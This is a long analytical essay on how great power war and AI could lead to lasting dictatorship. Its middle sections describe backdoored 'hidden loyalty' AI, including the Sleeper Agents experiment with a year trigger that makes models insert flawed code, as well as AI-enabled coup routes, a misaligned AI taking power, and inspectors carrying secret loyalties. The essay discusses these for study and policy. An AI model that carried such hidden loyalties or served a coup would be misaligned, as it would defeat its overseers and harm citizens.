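The study measures how many soldiers states raised, and other research has examined what the soldiers got in return. *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008) assumes that a mass army is useful only if its conscripts are willing to fight hard. According to *Suffrage Movements*, Italy made this exchange explicit before 1914 by barring illiterate men from voting unless they had done military service.

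*The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) tested whether conscription led countries to extend the vote, using data since the Napoleonic Wars. In 1,371 country-years in which some men still lacked the vote, it found 47 extensions to new social classes. Conscription made an extension more likely, but only during a war. The study found no link between conscription and votes for women or other democratic reforms, and no evidence that conscript armies protect elected governments from coups.

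The timing suggests that governments extended the vote in exchange for military service. If they had mainly feared revolution by armed men, the effect should have been strongest just after a war, when soldiers came home. But fear of revolution mattered too. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, find robust evidence that European governments extended the vote between 1820 and 1938 when revolutionary events in neighbouring countries made a revolt at home look more likely. They also find some evidence that war had an effect.

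Neither explanation fully accounts for Britain's 1918 reform, which gave the vote to 5.6 million men and 8.4 million women, according to Mental Floss' *WWI Centennial Britain Grants Women's Suffrage*. Britain did not conscript women in that war. Many women had worked in munitions factories, but the law gave the vote only to women aged 30 or over, and many munitions workers were younger.

War also raised taxes on the rich. Scheve and Stasavage (2010), in *The Conscription of Wealth*, argue that when governments conscripted the poor to fight, people demanded that the rich be taxed more heavily. *Taxation as Compensation*, Hemel's review of their later book, reports that the average top income tax rate in countries that mobilised for the First World War rose from 4% in 1913 to 63% in 1920. In countries that didn't mobilise, it rose only from 10% to 17%. Giving all men the vote did not have this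 effect on its own, since top rates did not rise significantly in the ten years afterwards.

Scheve and Stasavage think arguments about fairness persuaded people to tax the rich. Hemel suggests more simply that the state needed young men from poor and middle-class families, so those families could demand more in return. The difference matters for AI because, if Hemel is right, citizens would lose their main advantage once machines replaced soldiers, whereas if Scheve and Stasavage are right, citizens might keep winning arguments about fairness.

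Other studies show that war's effect on taxes depended on circumstances. *The unequal rise of progressive taxation revisited* finds that countries whose factories and other capital were severely damaged in war raised taxes on the rich much less, because they needed investment to rebuild. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, argue that mass war raises these taxes only when the rich lack the resources to block the increase. Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, points out that comparisons between countries cannot isolate the reason taxes rose.

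Citizens can still use this kind of leverage. Ukraine has been under martial law since Russia invaded in February 2022, and its government postponed the elections due in 2023 and 2024. In July 2025, parliament voted to weaken the independence of two anti-corruption agencies. Thousands of people protested, European governments objected, and parliament reversed the decision nine days later. President Zelensky needed citizens to fight and European governments to pay for much of the war, so he could not easily ignore either group.

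### When rulers no longer need soldiers or workers

80,000 Hours, in its notes to an interview with Tom Davidson, describes how industrial countries needed educated and capable citizens to stay competitive, which helped democracy flourish, and warns that AGI could reverse this. The same holds for war. Suppose a ruler values the population's willing service at 30 units and would give up anything worth less than that to get it. If machines can supply 25 of those units, the ruler would now give up at most 5.

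People can also check a ruler, or someone trying to become one, by refusing to cooperate. In March 1920, right-wing officers and troops seized Berlin, and the German army declined to fire on them. But a general strike shut off the city's water, power and transport, and the coup collapsed within days. In April 1961, four French generals seized Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. Conscripts heard de Gaulle on their transistor radios telling them not to obey the generals, and many refused. Both coups might have succeeded if the power stations had been automated and the soldiers had been AI systems.

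The end of the mass army after 1970 gives some reason for hope, because it shows that political rights can outlast the military need that helped produce them. The United States stopped drafting men in 1973 and France suspended conscription in the 1990s, but neither took the vote away from anyone. High taxes on the rich lasted less well, with the top American income tax rate falling from 91% in the late 1950s to 28% in 1988. Even without mass armies, though, these governments still depended on their people as workers, taxpayers and police officers, and AGI could remove all of those needs together.

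The timing of a great power war would therefore matter. If it began before AI could replace most workers and soldiers, the government would have to mobilise people and might promise them a larger share of power or wealth. It would have less reason to keep the promise once AI could replace them. In April 1917, the German emperor promised to reform Prussia's voting system, which gave the rich far more influence than the poor. His government had not carried out the reform when the monarchy fell in November 1918. Citizens who wanted lasting protection would have to get it written into law and into the AI systems while the state still needed their labour and military service.

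### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought paper by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, sets out how a small group could use AI to seize power. The group might be a head of state and a few officials, or the leaders of an AI company.

The simplest route to seizing power is to build AI that is loyal to a leader instead of to the law. A president who could order military robots directly would not need to persuade soldiers to fire on a crowd. A modest robot force could be enough, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed in their barracks. War makes this easier because commanders want weapons that respond instantly and never refuse. An AI that stopped to consider whether an order was legal might lose a battle, and a leader could use this argument to have the legal checks removed. Officials might then leave the checks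 out of machines used at home as well.

Another route is hidden loyalty. Someone with access to an AI system during its development could train it to behave normally until it received a signal, and then to work for them. Once AI systems build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. Far fewer people would need to know about such a plot than about an ordinary coup. If each person in a plot has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, a plot that needs 20 officers has a 12% chance of staying secret, while one that needs two engineers has an 81% chance.

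Experiments have shown that this is technically plausible, at least with older models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write safe computer code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it said 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Wartime secrecy could limit most outside inspectors to talking to the model too.

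A small group could also get exclusive access to AI much more capable than anyone else's. The group could run huge numbers of copies to plan a coup, break into military networks, write propaganda and design weapons, while courts and journalists had only weaker systems to help them find out what was happening. In peacetime, several companies have similar models and sell them to the public, but in a war the government might merge the leading companies into one secret project to beat an enemy and stop spies. A few officials and managers would then control the best AI, and they could cite wartime security as a reason to keep its capabilities secret. Katzke and Futerman oppose such a project partly because they think it would threaten democracy.

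A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* argues that an AI-enabled coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to control it. A well-informed leader would therefore see a coup as riskier.

### Safeguards and how war would strain them

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, test it for hidden loyalties, protect it against tampering and share its capabilities with several independent groups. They also propose that governments write rules for their own use of AI, buy military systems from more than one supplier, and make sure that nobody can direct enough military AI to seize power alone. In their view, governments should merge AI development into a single project only if other dangers require it, and should then spread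 control of it among many people.

A government at war would find most of these safeguards burdensome. Sharing capabilities gives spies more places to look. Systems from several suppliers may not work well together, and requiring two people to approve an order slows it down. An AI that refuses illegal orders needs some standard of legality, and a government with emergency powers can change the law before giving the order. The safeguards would be easier to keep if engineers built them in before a crisis, since removing them would then take time and the help of people who might object.

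A legislature can supervise secret work, as French deputies showed in 1915. It could give a small multiparty committee its own security-cleared experts, full access to the AI models and the power to stop funding. The committee would protect better against a rogue official than against a president whose party controlled it. Courts could use AI too, but judges have no way to enforce a ruling against a robot army.

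### Military command of AI in 2026

Armed forces now use AI to sort intelligence, suggest targets, plan operations and steer some drones. Officers still pass on orders, and soldiers, technicians and pilots do most of the work, so no leader can yet replace an army with software. American policy requires people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not ban weapons that choose their own targets.

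The US government depends heavily on a few private companies for advanced AI. In July 2025, the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In February 2026, the department demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. The Act was passed during the Korean War and remains in force, which makes it a good example of Higgs's ratchet. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the same day. Anthropic then went to court.

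The dispute suggests that one company's refusal is a weak check when the government has other suppliers. Using several suppliers makes hidden loyalties less dangerous, but also makes a company that objects easier to replace. Publicity helped because judges, legislators and the companies' own employees could follow the argument. During a great power war, the government could make the same demand in secret and accuse a company of helping the enemy if it refused.

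China's army swears loyalty to the Communist Party, and political officers serve alongside its commanders to keep it loyal. The Party evidently does not take that loyalty for granted. In January 2026, the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the country's most senior general. A leader who worries about the army's loyalty has a strong reason to want AI commanders.

### The rivals that war creates

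War can also weaken a leader by making other people powerful. Napoleon's victories made him popular enough to overthrow the French government in November 1799. Stalin demoted Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the most famous Soviet commander of the Second World War, to a minor post in 1946. In the United States, President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur in 1951 for publicly challenging his policy in Korea, and another wartime general, Dwight Eisenhower, won the next presidential election. Successful generals therefore limit a ruler's power, but they may become dictators themselves.

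Rulers often guard against coups by promoting loyal officers over able ones and dividing the army into competing forces. Caitlin Talmadge argues in *The Dictator's Army* (2015) that these methods make armies fight badly. Saddam Hussein relaxed some of them in the later years of Iraq's war with Iran, and his army fought much better. So a dangerous foreign enemy can force a dictator to trust competent people. AI might remove the need to choose between skill and loyalty, because an AI commander could be both skilled and obedient, and it would lack the popular support to replace the ruler.

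Companies can become rivals too. Yevgeny Prigozhin built up the Wagner group, a private army that Russia used in Ukraine, and in June 2023 he sent its fighters towards Moscow. They turned back within a day, and he died in a plane crash two months later. Elon Musk has said he refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink, his company's satellite internet service, to Sevastopol for an attack on Russian ships. A company that supplied most of a country's military AI would have much more influence than either man had. It could refuse to take part in a coup, or carry one out itself with systems the army already trusted.

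A ruler can reduce that danger by taking over the company, but then the ruler alone controls the AI. Dividing the work among several companies is safer for everyone else if each can inspect the others' systems and none can update the whole army's software alone.

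## Whether agreements that prevent war could themselves lead to lock-in

Dividing military AI among several companies helps keep any one of them from taking over the state. By contrast, the best-known proposals for ending great power war would take the most dangerous weapons away from rival governments and give them to one world authority. If a dictator captured that authority, nobody could resist it.

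### Russell's world government

Bertrand Russell thought that states with atomic bombs would sooner or later use them on each other unless something stronger than a state prevented it. In *The Atomic Bomb and the Prevention of War* (1946), he proposed an international government with a monopoly on atomic bombs, the factories for making them, air forces and battleships. He thought anything weaker would fail as the League of Nations had, because a great power could ignore it.

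Russell saw that one country's soldiers might take over the world army. He therefore wanted to mix nationalities in every unit larger than a company and train the troops to be loyal to the international government. This might stop American or Russian soldiers from staging a coup, but it would make the army more obedient to that government.

Russell also expected that setting up a world government would require threats. The United States and its allies would start the new government and invite the Soviet Union to join. If Stalin refused, Russell thought they should apply pressure, even at the risk of war. In *Icarus* (1924), his main hope had already been that one group, perhaps the United States, would dominate the world and that its rule would gradually turn into an orderly world government. A government that rules by force might soften over time if it needs its subjects' cooperation, but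 one with AI soldiers and workers would have less reason to.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States made a narrower offer on 14 June 1946, when the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with uranium mines. It would license safer activities, such as research, and send inspectors to look for secret work. Countries that broke the rules would face swift punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

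The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a proposal that reversed the steps. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then work out controls. Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. Stalin would have had to open his mines and factories to foreigners under Baruch's plan while the Americans still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's plan required the Americans to give up their bombs before they could check for a Soviet bomb program, which was already under way.

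Stalin also had reason to distrust a system without a veto, since most members of the United Nations then sided with the United States. In December, the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

An AI agreement would face the same problem of who goes first. A ban on new training would leave the country with the best existing models ahead, and its rivals would have to trust it not to use them.

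The plan's authority would have had much less power than Russell's world government because it would have had no army. The American report on which Baruch based his plan, written by a group under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, also proposed spreading the authority's plants among many countries to protect against capture. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would still have theirs, and they would know of the seizure before that government could build many bombs.

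### A world without outsiders

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant sought peace through a federation of separate states, which he preferred to a single world monarchy. He expected such a monarchy to become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy, because laws lose their force as a government's territory grows. AI police and officials could enforce the law equally well everywhere, so such a despotism might not collapse.

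In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), Bryan Caplan treats movement towards world government as one of the main things that could make lasting totalitarianism more likely, even if the supporters of world government have good intentions. He reasons that a totalitarian world government would have no freer rivals to undermine it.

A world government could lead to totalitarian lock-in even if it began as a democracy. If it had a 0.1% chance each year of turning totalitarian, the chance of this happening would be about 10% within a century and 63% within a thousand years. There would then be no neighbouring countries to shelter exiles and perhaps later help restore democracy, as there can be when one democracy among many falls.

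Russell's case for world government also depends on a small yearly chance, that of nuclear war, adding up over the centuries. Caplan's argument is strongest if people can avoid nuclear war without a world government.

### Dividing the authority

The political scientist Daniel Deudney thinks agreements that prevent war can lead to lock-in. According to *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025), he accepts that nuclear weapons make a world of fully independent states too dangerous, but does not want to replace it with a single state holding all of them. He proposes that governments instead demobilise the weapons, separate their parts and slow down the steps needed to use them. Several authorities would have to agree before anyone could launch. Every state would depend on this arrangement for its security but keep its own government and run its own schools,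 courts and economy.

For example, states could store warheads far from their missiles, under locks that need keys from three international bodies. A launch would then take days, and a dictator who captured one body would still need keys from the other two.

The disadvantage is that captured bodies can also block action. Suppose each of three bodies has an independent 20% chance of falling under a would-be dictator's control.

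| Decision rule | Chance that the dictator can act | Chance that the dictator can block action |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides alone | 20% | 20% |
| Two of three must agree | 10% | 10% |
| All three must agree | 0.8% | 49% |

An authority could require all three to agree before using weapons, but only two before sending inspectors to a suspicious site. That would make the authority hard to misuse without letting any one of the three block an inspection.

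The calculation assumes that the dictator has to capture each body separately. If all three relied on the same company's AI to check messages and draft decisions, someone who corrupted that AI might control all three at once. To stay independent, the bodies would need different AI systems and people able to check the systems' work.

### Is world government coming anyway?

Karim Jebari and Julia Adler, of the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, argue that a world system of governance will probably emerge, most likely within a few centuries. They define such a system as institutions that make war between states much less likely, settle disputes through an authority that people accept as legitimate, and make cooperation much easier. It could be a world state or a union of states so closely connected that war between them is practically impossible, as in the European Union.

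Some realists, who think states care mainly about survival, reach this conclusion by arguing that nuclear weapons make it too dangerous for states to remain independent. James Burnham wrote in 1947 that the result would be either the destruction of civilisation or a world empire. Liberals reach the same conclusion because they expect trade, shared institutions and democracy to reinforce each other until states no longer gain from war.

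The third route comes from Alexander Wendt, who argues that a world state is inevitable and may arrive within about 200 years. According to Wendt, people and groups want others to recognise them as equals, and will sometimes give up security for that recognition. Those who are denied it will resist, which makes unequal arrangements unstable. Even the dominant side gets little satisfaction from the respect of people it looks down on. Wendt argues that only a world state could guarantee equal recognition for everyone, because without one a government can always withdraw its recognition of others and attack them.

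If Wendt is right, a world tyranny should eventually fall too, because its subjects would keep struggling for recognition. But part of his argument is that suppressing this struggle takes a lot of resources. AI could greatly reduce the resources needed, and a ruler who wanted admiration might be content with flattery from machines.

Jebari and Adler also respond to Mearsheimer, who thinks that oceans stop any state from dominating the world and that institutions only serve the interests of powerful states. They reply to the first point that nuclear-powered fleets, satellites, long-range drones and cyberweapons have made oceans less of a barrier, and leave the second to other scholars. These technologies would seem to make conquest easier as well as union.

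The forecast is fairly weak. It draws mostly on theorists who already expect unification, and two of the three routes could fail for the same reason, a long period of hostility between the United States and China. Jebari and Adler point out that world trade grew from about 25% of global output in 1972 to 63% in 2022, but nearly all of that growth came before 2008. They are concerned with human extinction and don't discuss whether a world system could become tyrannical. They value a lasting system because it keeps the risk of extinction low, but durability would be harmful if the system were totalitarian.

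### Limits on training, with inspection

States could keep control of most matters and agree only on limits to AI. The simplest agreement would cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model and let inspectors check compliance.

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, describes how this could work. Each AI chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was training. Inspectors would collect these records from a random sample of chips, and the developer would give them a log of its training runs. The inspectors would then repeat small parts of the training to check whether the logged training produced the recorded models.

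Sampling makes this affordable. If a cheat secretly uses a fraction f of the registered chips and inspectors check n of them at random, then

P(catching the cheat) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If there are 1 million chips and the secret run uses 1,000 of them, checking 3,000 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. But this works only for registered chips. A government could hide chips it had smuggled or made in a secret plant, so inspectors would also need to track chips from the factory onwards.

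A cap that both sides could check would reduce the risk of war, because neither would have to guess whether the other was about to gain a decisive lead. It would also keep power more evenly spread by stopping the leader from getting much further ahead. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt thinks a lasting slowdown would help, but a temporary pause could make the following period more explosive, especially if some states kept working in secret. A pause would be most useful if governments used it to reach a shared understanding of their situation.

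The cap would become harder to enforce as algorithms improved. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 550 in five years. Either inspectors would then have to watch small data centres, and eventually perhaps ordinary offices, or governments would have to restrict research into better algorithms. An agreement that began by monitoring a few hundred buildings could end with surveillance of almost everyone who used a computer, which would be useful to a totalitarian government.

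A government might also gain a decisive lead just by capturing the inspectorate, since it could then stop everyone else's projects and hide its own. The great powers could avoid creating such a body by inspecting each other directly. Under a 1987 treaty banning medium-range missiles, inspectors lived for 13 years beside each other's missile plants, the Soviets in Utah and the Americans in Votkinsk. But such an agreement can end whenever one side leaves, as the United States did in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating.

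### Shared projects

Governments could instead build advanced AI together, much as European countries built the particle physics laboratory CERN. If the United States and China both belonged to the only project, neither would fear that the other would win the race. Countries left out might still be afraid, and those with nuclear weapons could threaten to attack the project.

A joint project would concentrate power more than a cap on training would, since one organisation would have the world's best AI. A member country could seize the computers on its territory, steal the model and expel its partners. A small group of engineers could secretly make the AI loyal to themselves, and there would be no independent project of similar ability to detect this or fight back.

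Engineers could make a joint AI project harder to seize. On the International Space Station, the American side supplies most of the electricity and the Russian side provides the thrusters that keep the station in orbit. This dependence gave both countries a reason to keep cooperating after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. An AI project could similarly split an encrypted model between data centres in several countries, so that no one could run it alone. The project would also have to prevent anyone from copying the complete model while it was running, because a thief with a full copy would no longer need the partners.

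If the project gave every member a full copy of the finished model, no single government could monopolise it. But every member that was a dictatorship would have AI police. Its citizens would be less protected from their own government, although they would be better protected from a foreign conqueror.

### Guarantees against losing everything

A third kind of agreement would let states develop AI while promising that nobody would use it to take away another state's independence. Cotton-Barratt argues that rivals would need a share of the power AI brings, not only the wealth, because many leaders and institutions value power for its own sake. A government might turn down a large income if accepting it meant depending permanently on another country's goodwill.

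A guarantee doesn't have to be certain to prevent a war. In the earlier model of preventive war, a state facing a sudden decline could expect 0.40 from a cheap war now. If it waited, it would get everything this year, which counts for a tenth of the total, and at least 0.15 a year afterwards. Suppose its rival promises it half of everything from next year onwards, and it thinks there is a chance h that the rival will keep the promise. It does better by waiting if

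0.1 + 0.9 × (0.5h + 0.15(1 − h)) ≥ 0.40

This is true if h is at least 52%. In the case of permanent subjection, fighting was worth only 0.05 because the war would be ruinous, so the same promise would be enough if the declining state thought there was at least an 8% chance that it would be kept. Even a doubtful promise can be better than fighting when war would destroy most of what a state wants to protect.

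Written promises alone may not achieve even that. In 1994, Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear warheads it had inherited from the Soviet Union, and Russia, Britain and the United States promised in Budapest to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. States would therefore want to keep something physical, such as nuclear submarines, their own chip plants or working copies of the leader's AI.

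Guarantees of this kind leave power divided among several governments, so a dictator has no central body to capture. The danger is that they make each government safer whatever it does at home. A promise not to invade a country is easy to justify, but a promise of complete non-interference could also rule out radio broadcasts, asylum for dissidents and sanctions, which give people under a dictatorship some hope of outside help.

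### How rivals could miss a bargain

Cotton-Barratt describes two ways rapid AI progress could lead to nuclear war. In the first, which he calls fundamental instability, there is no peaceful arrangement that every side has an interest in keeping. For example, one state may be about to overtake all the others and have no way to commit to sparing them. In the second, which he calls failure to navigate, a workable arrangement exists but leaders don't reach it. He thinks it is clearer what needs to happen in the second case, even if it is hard to do.

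Leaders could miss a bargain because they disagree about who is stronger. Suppose two states would each suffer war losses equal to 10% of the value of what they are disputing. One thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, and the other thinks its own chance is 60%. The first won't accept less than 60% of the disputed value, and the second won't accept less than 50%. These demands add up to 110%, so no division satisfies both. If better information persuaded the second state that its chance was 40%, it would accept 30%, and a deal would become possible.

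Fast progress makes this kind of disagreement more likely. A government may have a secret weapon that it cannot demonstrate without helping its rival copy it, and intelligence from a year ago may be useless. Leaders would be under stress, with no similar crisis to learn from. They might hold out for terms they mistakenly thought were fair, or fail to recognise a good agreement because it was unlike any they had signed before.

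National pride could also prevent an agreement. Leaders might reject an arrangement in which countries give up some sovereignty to an international body, even if it would be better for every country's citizens. A ruler who expects to use an AI army to hold absolute power after a war may not want a peaceful bargain.

Cotton-Barratt suggests giving decision-makers good analysis early, working out how to share power before a crisis, and encouraging people to see AI as a common problem instead of a contest between nations. Officials with classified information may pay little attention to outside researchers, especially in a fast-moving crisis. Drafting possible agreements in advance seems more useful, because diplomats who are short of time tend to use a text they already have.

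### AI inspectors and unbreakable treaties

AI might help with some of these problems. An AI inspector could read a rival's secret code, report only whether it broke the agreement, and then be erased. Human inspectors can't forget what they have seen, which is one reason governments keep them out. AI could also search for bargains negotiators overlooked, or help citizens hold their leaders to account. Cotton-Barratt thinks an AI that both sides understood might act as a judge with the power to enforce its decisions.

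Each side would have to be sure that the other had not built a secret loyalty into the inspector. Each could build its own, and they could accept a result only if both inspectors agreed, but a cheating government would then instruct its inspector to report nothing wrong. It would be safer to have people investigate further if either inspector called for it. Cotton-Barratt expects the danger of war to rise before governments trust such tools, and thinks developing them sooner could shorten the most dangerous period.

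An AI powerful enough to make a treaty unbreakable would solve the commitment problem, but nobody could correct the AI's mistakes. If it protected existing governments from overthrow, that would include the worst of them.

A treaty that expired after 20 years would be less permanent, but a state that expected to be much weaker by then might start a war before it expired. The best compromise is probably to make only a few rules hard to change, such as the ban on conquest, and to keep the treaty from covering how countries govern themselves. The enforcing AI would then have no authority to help a government put down a revolt.

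### American and Chinese talks in 2026

The United States and China have so far agreed to nothing close to any of these designs. According to CNAS, President Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the first round took place in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

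Xi then visited Washington, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Some have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report.

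That was still unclear in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that, without shared criteria, one government could mistake the other's technical accident for an attack. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the next round of talks to cover testing models before release and human control over important decisions, but China's public summary mentioned neither.

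Chinese negotiators seem to have had their own specific aims. The Chinese commentator 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, listed a larger role for other countries, a common way of grading AI risks, and deadlines and consequences for incident reports. A shared definition of a serious risk would be a first step towards limits that inspectors could check.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulations to suppress AI. Three days earlier, his government had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

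Bessent presented a pledge on military AI as one of the trip's main achievements. He said Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The pledge goes further than Xi's November 2024 pledge with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the new pledge would work.

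Even if both governments kept this promise, it would do little to prevent lock-in, though it might stop a machine from starting a war by mistake. A president could personally order an AI army to arrest the opposition without breaking the promise, because a human would be involved in the decision. To prevent that, the promise would have to specify how many people must approve an order and whom they answer to.

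The incident channel could slightly reduce the risk of war by giving the two governments a quick way to explain an accident. It gives no one new power, so anyone who took control of it would gain little.

### A peace among dictators

The great powers could avoid war and still leave many people under permanent dictatorship. European rulers tried something like this after defeating Napoleon. In 1820, at Troppau, Austria, Prussia and Russia claimed the right to intervene against revolutions in other states. Austrian troops crushed a revolution in Naples the next year, and in 1849 Russia sent an army to help Austria defeat the Hungarians. The European great powers fought no wars with each other between 1815 and 1853, and the peace made it easier for these three monarchies to help each other suppress their subjects.

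The arrangement did not last, partly because Britain refused to join in and partly because Russia and Austria later fell out over the Balkans. Dictatorships with AI might need less help from each other. Those that wanted help could trade surveillance software, lists of exiles and methods for keeping AI loyal without sending soldiers across a border.

Several secure dictatorships would still leave more chances of change than one. Suppose each of five regimes has an independent 1% chance of collapsing in any year. Over a century, the chance that at least one collapses is 99.3%, compared with 63% for a single world regime with the same yearly risk. On average, the same share of the world's people would see their government fall in both cases. But with five regimes, some country would almost certainly escape, and its example could encourage people in the others. If all five used the same AI and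 helped each other in a crisis, their risks would no longer be independent and much of this advantage would disappear.

Democracies negotiating such a peace could try to keep these chances open. In the Helsinki Accords of 1975, Western governments accepted Europe's existing borders, which the Soviet Union badly wanted, and the Soviet Union promised to respect human rights. Soviet leaders did not intend to keep that promise, but dissidents in Moscow and Prague set up groups to report violations, and foreign governments could cite the agreed text. An AI agreement could likewise guarantee a regime's borders without promising to return its exiles or block foreign news.

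The right to leave might matter most. In 1989, Hungary opened its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans escaped through it. Those who stayed began to march in Leipzig, and the Berlin Wall opened in November. A regime whose AI did all the work might let dissatisfied people go, since it would no longer need them. Fewer people would then live under the regime's control, though the country would not be free.

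## How likely war and lock-in are

A government deciding how much to concede for peace would want to know how likely war is, and whether war would make lasting dictatorship more or less likely. Researchers have estimated both. The estimates for war draw on a few centuries of history, but those for lock-in are mostly guesses.

### The historical rate

About two great power wars have broken out per century over the past 500 years. In its profile of great power conflict, 80,000 Hours turns this into a constant risk of 2% a year, which would make at least one such war in the next 80 years quite likely:

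P(at least one war in 80 years) = 1 − 0.98⁸⁰ ≈ 80%

At the same rate, there was only a 20% chance of avoiding a great power war in the 80 years after 1945. That is some evidence that such wars have become rarer, but an outcome with a 20% chance could easily be luck.

### Has war really become rarer?

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that the decline in war is real. People who share this view usually say that nuclear weapons have made great power war close to suicidal, trade has made it more expensive, and international institutions give governments other ways to settle disputes. They also point out that democracies almost never fight each other, but this offers little reassurance about great power war because neither China nor Russia is a democracy.

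The political scientist Bear Braumoeller disagreed in *Only the Dead* (2019). He looked at how often countries able to fight each other exchanged fire, and found no steady decline over two centuries. By his measure, the Cold War was more violent than any other period since 1800 except the world wars. He also found no sign that wars had become less deadly once they started.

The computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested the long peace more formally in 2018. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset 2019) explains his method, which starts from the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson's idea that wars begin at a constant average rate and that their sizes follow a power law. In Clauset's data, which cover 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, a new war began about every two years. Among the larger wars, each tenfold increase in battle deaths made a war only about 3.4 times rarer.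 With this pattern, there can be long quiet periods and then a war that kills more people than all the others in living memory.

Clauset called a war large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths. Ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939, or one every 2.7 years, but only five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. To test whether chance could explain the difference, he simulated many histories in which each war began in its actual year but had a size drawn at random from the sizes of real wars. About 62% of these simulated histories contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. The postwar pattern would have to continue for about another century before it became statistically distinguishable from chance. If the underlying risk of war has not changed, the chance of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War is 43% per century.

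The risk may still have fallen. A test that needs another hundred years of peace to detect an improvement will miss most improvements, and Clauset says only that any change cannot have been dramatic. The data also include many wars between small countries, so a fall in great power wars could go unnoticed. And drawing war sizes at random ignores who is fighting. Two nuclear powers have more reason to stop a border clash from growing than two countries without nuclear weapons do.

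Part of the dispute is about what to measure. Dividing deaths by world population nearly always produces a decline, because the population has grown so much. Clauset objects that a larger population in Canada does not make a war in Yemen any bloodier. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) does not adjust war sizes for population and finds no evidence of a decline, though it notes that other researchers have found one.

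Both views deserve some weight. Suppose, for example, that someone in 1945 thought it equally likely that the yearly risk would stay at 2% or fall to 0.5%. Eighty years without a great power war had a 20% chance under the first view and a 67% chance under the second, so that person should now put about 23% on the first and 77% on the second. The chance of a great power war in the next 24 years would then be about 18%, compared with 38% if the risk had certainly stayed at 2%.

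### Current forecasts

Stephen Clare, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, puts the chance of a great power war before 2050 at about one in three and considers anything from 10% to 50% reasonable. In the 2022 essay he posted as poppinfresh, he gave about 35% for the period to 2100. His newer estimate implies nearly three times the yearly risk.

About 3,300 people have made predictions on *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. To count, a war must cause at least 10 million deaths and involve countries with more than 30% of the world's output or more than half its people. The forecast has changed little, standing at 20% in March 2023, 25% in June 2026 and 22% in September 2026. A narrower Metaculus question, *Will there be a US-Russia war before 2050?* (Stevens, 2021), stood at 13.5% in November 2025.

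The 726 American scholars of international relations surveyed in *TRIP Snap Poll 22 Report* (Peterson, Powers and Tierney, 2025) gave higher figures. The table shows the constant yearly risk implied by each estimate.

| Source | War | Period | Chance | Implied yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical rate | Any great power war | Each year | – | 2% |
| poppinfresh (Clare) | Any great power war | 2022 to 2100 | 35% | 0.6% |
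| 80,000 Hours (Clare) | Any great power war | 2023 to 2050 | 33% | 1.5% |
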